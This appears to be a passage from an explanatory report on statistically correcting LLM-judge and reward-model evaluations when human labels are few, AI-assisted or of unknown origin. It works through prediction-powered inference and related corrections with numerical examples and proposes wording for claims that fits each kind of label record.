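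*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a method that needs no human labels. It combines three or more models and assumes that their errors are unrelated after accounting for the true label and observable features of each text, such as its difficulty. The paper recommends using models from different families and provides statistical checks of the assumption. This assumption is hard to meet for preference labels. In the Preference Dissection study, models of similar size had much the same preferences, and if all the models share a preference that people lack, the method could mistake it for the true label.

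Verified human labels are a more direct remedy. Suppose the developer draws 400 items at random from the test set, has people label them under supervision, and finds that the reward model matches 65% of these labels. The margin of error is about 4.7 points, so the model's accuracy on human judgments is probably between 60% and 70%, a narrower range than any number of labels from unknown sources could give.

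### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Model labels can still be useful to a developer who can afford only a few hundred human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with an estimate from many model labels and then correct it, using a small set of items that have both kinds of label. For an average, the method is:

estimate = average model label on the large set − average of (model label − human label) on the small set

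The second term measures how far the model is off, and the method makes no assumption about how or why it errs.

For example, a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot's answers to the old one's. A model judge picks the new chatbot on 60% of 10,000 pairs. The developer then draws another 500 pairs at random from the same source and has both people and the judge label them. People pick the new chatbot on 270 pairs (54%) and the judge picks it on 310 (62%). The judge's rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the developer subtracts 8 from 60 and estimates that people prefer the new chatbot on 52% of pairs.

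The 95% confidence interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (model label − human label) / n + variance of model labels / N)

n is the size of the small set and N is the size of the large one. If the judge and the people disagreed on 50 of the 500 pairs, the margin is 2.8 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 54% with a margin of 4.4 points.

The gain disappears if the judge disagrees with people too often. If the two disagreed on 160 of the 500 pairs, an agreement rate of 68%, the margin would be 5.0 points, wider than if the judge were ignored. That rate is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 pairs that they had already compared. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, so that the method can leave out model labels where it does not predict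 agreement.

The more general solution in *PPI++* (2023) is to multiply the model labels by a number, λ, in both terms of the formula. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value never produces a wider interval than human labels alone, although in practice one has to estimate it from the data.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calculates the savings from such a method when comparing translation systems. The share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and automatic scores. By the same rule, the judge in the example would save about 60% of the human labels if it agreed with people on 90% of pairs, but only about 12% if it agreed on 68%. The paper presents automatic scores as a way to reduce the cost of human annotation, not as a replacement for it.

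Another correction uses the judge's error rates directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's results with the same formula that corrects for an AI-text detector's mistakes. In the example, the detection rate is how often the judge picks the new chatbot when people do (265 of 270 pairs), and the false-positive rate is how often it picks the new chatbot when people prefer the old one (45 of 230). The corrected rate is 51%, close to the 52% from the other method.

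This formula becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it divides by the difference between those two rates, which is then close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on two chatbots' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the difference for one judge was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's, and a correction that used one chatbot's error rates for both gave a confident result in the wrong direction. A developer comparing two chatbots therefore needs human labels on answers from each.

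Pooling the two kinds of label without correction is worse. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that analyses of pooled labels reported nonexistent effects 30% to 38% of the time, compared with the accepted rate of 5%. One correction method brought this down to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, using them alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones.

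### If the "human" labels are assisted

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labels in the small set are correct, or "gold-standard". Suppose instead that the annotators in the example saw the judge's verdict on each of the 500 pairs and were swayed by it, as people were in the theme-labeling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. They now choose the new chatbot on 300 pairs instead of 270 and disagree with the judge on only 20.

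| | Unaided annotators | Annotators who saw the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the new chatbot | 54% | 60% |
| Disagreed with the judge | 50 pairs | 20 pairs |
| Correction | −8 points | −2 points |
| Final estimate | 52% ± 2.8 | 58% ± 2.0 |

The second estimate is wrong by six points but looks more precise, because fewer disagreements make the interval narrower. If the annotators had approved every verdict, the correction would be zero and the method would return the judge's own 60%. The developer could not detect the error from the calculation. Annotators who secretly consulted the same model would cause the same error.

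*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether the items that chatbots recommended were really in catalogs such as Amazon's, and used human labels to correct for the judge's mistakes. The paper discloses that the labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, "which anchors toward it". It also argues that using one model to check another isn't circular, because human labels anchor the judge. Displaying the verdict weakens that argument, since it may have produced some of the agreement between the labelers and the judge. The effect may be small for a factual question like this one, and readers can allow for it only because the paper reports it.

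Chew and Williams (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. They point out that the usual correction "inherits the human bias" if the human labels are inaccurate. Their method has experts settle the labels for a random part of the human-labeled set, uses those to correct the remaining human labels, and then corrects the model labels. In their experiments, this reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert-settled labels alone.

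A developer who doubts a batch of 500 remote labels could adapt the design by having supervised annotators relabel 100 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the original labels. Chew and Williams assume that the final layer of labels is correct, which may not hold if annotators review the original labels and approve a chatbot's answers.

### Does it matter who made a label?

All of this assumes that a label's origin matters, which some researchers would dispute. They could argue that a model learns the same thing from a correct label, whoever made it. This is convincing for tasks with checkable answers, where one can measure a label's accuracy without knowing its source.

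Statistical tests extend the argument to tasks without an answer key. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) justifies replacing human annotators if a model does about as well as most of them, allowing for its lower cost. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapt the idea to datasets in which different people labeled different items. Their test repeatedly draws at least three human labels per item, swaps one for the model's label and measures the change in agreement. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a set margin, normally 10%. With that margin, if agreement among the people (Krippendorff's alpha) is 0.40, it can fall no lower than 0.34 for the model to pass.

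Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a developer has to run the test on the task in question.

The test also needs human labels of known origin. Omar and colleagues write that for tasks such as judging response quality, "human judgment defines the correct label". If the people in the comparison had consulted the model being tested, its labels would resemble theirs and it would pass more easily. The test also can't detect mistakes that people and the model share. It looks for the signal that annotators have in common, and Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group. They suggest running the test separately for each group when that matters.

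*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls human labels an unreliable standard because people are biased, disagree with one another and may struggle to assess long or complex answers. That is a good reason to prefer a model's labels for finding errors in a technical answer, but it doesn't make those labels human preferences. In Preference Dissection, people penalized severe errors less than GPT-4-Turbo did. A reward model that follows GPT-4-Turbo's judgments may be better for users, but it predicts those people's choices less accurately.

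"Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true whoever labels it, but "people find this answer kinder" is a claim about people. Fiedler points out that a model judge's uncorrected win rate estimates the judge's preference, not the human one. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that when a judgment depends on values, a model and a panel of human experts should judge the same items independently. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts model ratings as substitutes in low-stakes settings with a well-defined question, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for matters such as safety and mental health.

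The most serious objection to this view is that unaided labels may not express preferences either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot based on the wording. In two datasets of human ratings of AI responses and prompts, removing the annotators who answered most inconsistently reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly argues that a model judge's agreement with human labels proves little if those labels don't measure what they should.

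So an "unaided" grade is not enough to support a claim about preferences. But the objection is no reason to think that a model's label is closer to anyone's preference, and a judge trained to match unstable answers would learn the instability too. The objection also makes records of label sources more important. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether annotators give the same answer when an item returns later or in different words. An annotator who pastes every item into a chatbot could easily pass, because the chatbot's answers may be steadier than those of a person without an opinion. Consistency is therefore good evidence of a preference only if the answers are the annotator's own.

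Another reply is that annotators looked things up and asked colleagues long before chatbots, and people still called their labels human. In the survey of researchers by Velutharambath and colleagues, four respondents asked whether "cheating" by crowdworkers is new, and two thought crowdsourced data was already so poor that models might not make it much worse.

Using a chatbot is sometimes like using a search engine, as when an annotator looks up the date of a battle. But a chatbot will also give a verdict on which of two responses is better if asked, which a search engine seldom does. Wang and colleagues made this distinction for HelpSteer3-Preference, encouraging web searches but banning language models.

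Chatbots can also give thousands of annotators the same answer, which older aids rarely did. Suppose five people judge an item and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. If all five copy a chatbot that is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is also wrong 30% of the time, which is no better than a single annotator.

### Wording that fits the record

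A developer can avoid most of these problems by claiming no more than the record supports. The examples below use the seven grades to show how to word a claim about a 75% score under different records. All percentages are invented for illustration except 75% and those worked out above.

| What the record shows | Defensible wording |
|---|---|
| Unaided, under supervision | "The reward model agreed with 200 US annotators, who worked without AI, on 75% of pairs." |
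| A ban on models, but no monitoring | "It agreed with annotators on 75% of pairs. We told them not to use AI but did not check." |
| Consulted | "It agreed with annotators on 75% of pairs. They reported asking a chatbot about 12% of them." |
| Suggested or reviewed | "It matched 75% of labels that annotators settled after seeing a model's proposal. They changed 3% of the proposals." |
| Sampled | "It matched 75% of a model's labels. People agreed with that model on 70% of a random sample of 300." |
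| Unchecked or second-generation | "It matched 75% of the labels from this version of this model." |
| A mixture, with the source of each label | "It matched 65% of the human labels and 90% of the model labels." |
| A mixture, with only the proportions | "It matched 75% of the labels, of which models made 40%. Its accuracy on the human labels is between 58% and 100%." |
| Unknown | "It matched 75% of the labels in this dataset. We do not know who or what made them." |

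For second-generation labels, the developer should also name the source of the labels that trained the labeling model. A test on UltraFeedback belongs in the "sampled" row.

Most of the wording refers to agreement with particular annotators rather than to "human preferences". To use that phrase, a developer would also need evidence that the annotators chose consistently and resembled the people being described. A developer with unaided labels from 200 Americans could write "the preferences of our annotators" if the annotators answered repeated items the same way, but would need a broader sample to write about people in general.

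A few hundred verified human test labels can support the claim that a model predicts what people choose, even if nobody knows where its training labels came from. The 2025 Skywork project's private test set of human judgments supports a claim of this kind. No test score can establish that a model was trained on human feedback, because that depends on the training labels. A developer without records of where those labels came from could write "we trained this model on preference data of mixed or unknown origin" and report how well the model predicts a verified set of human choices.
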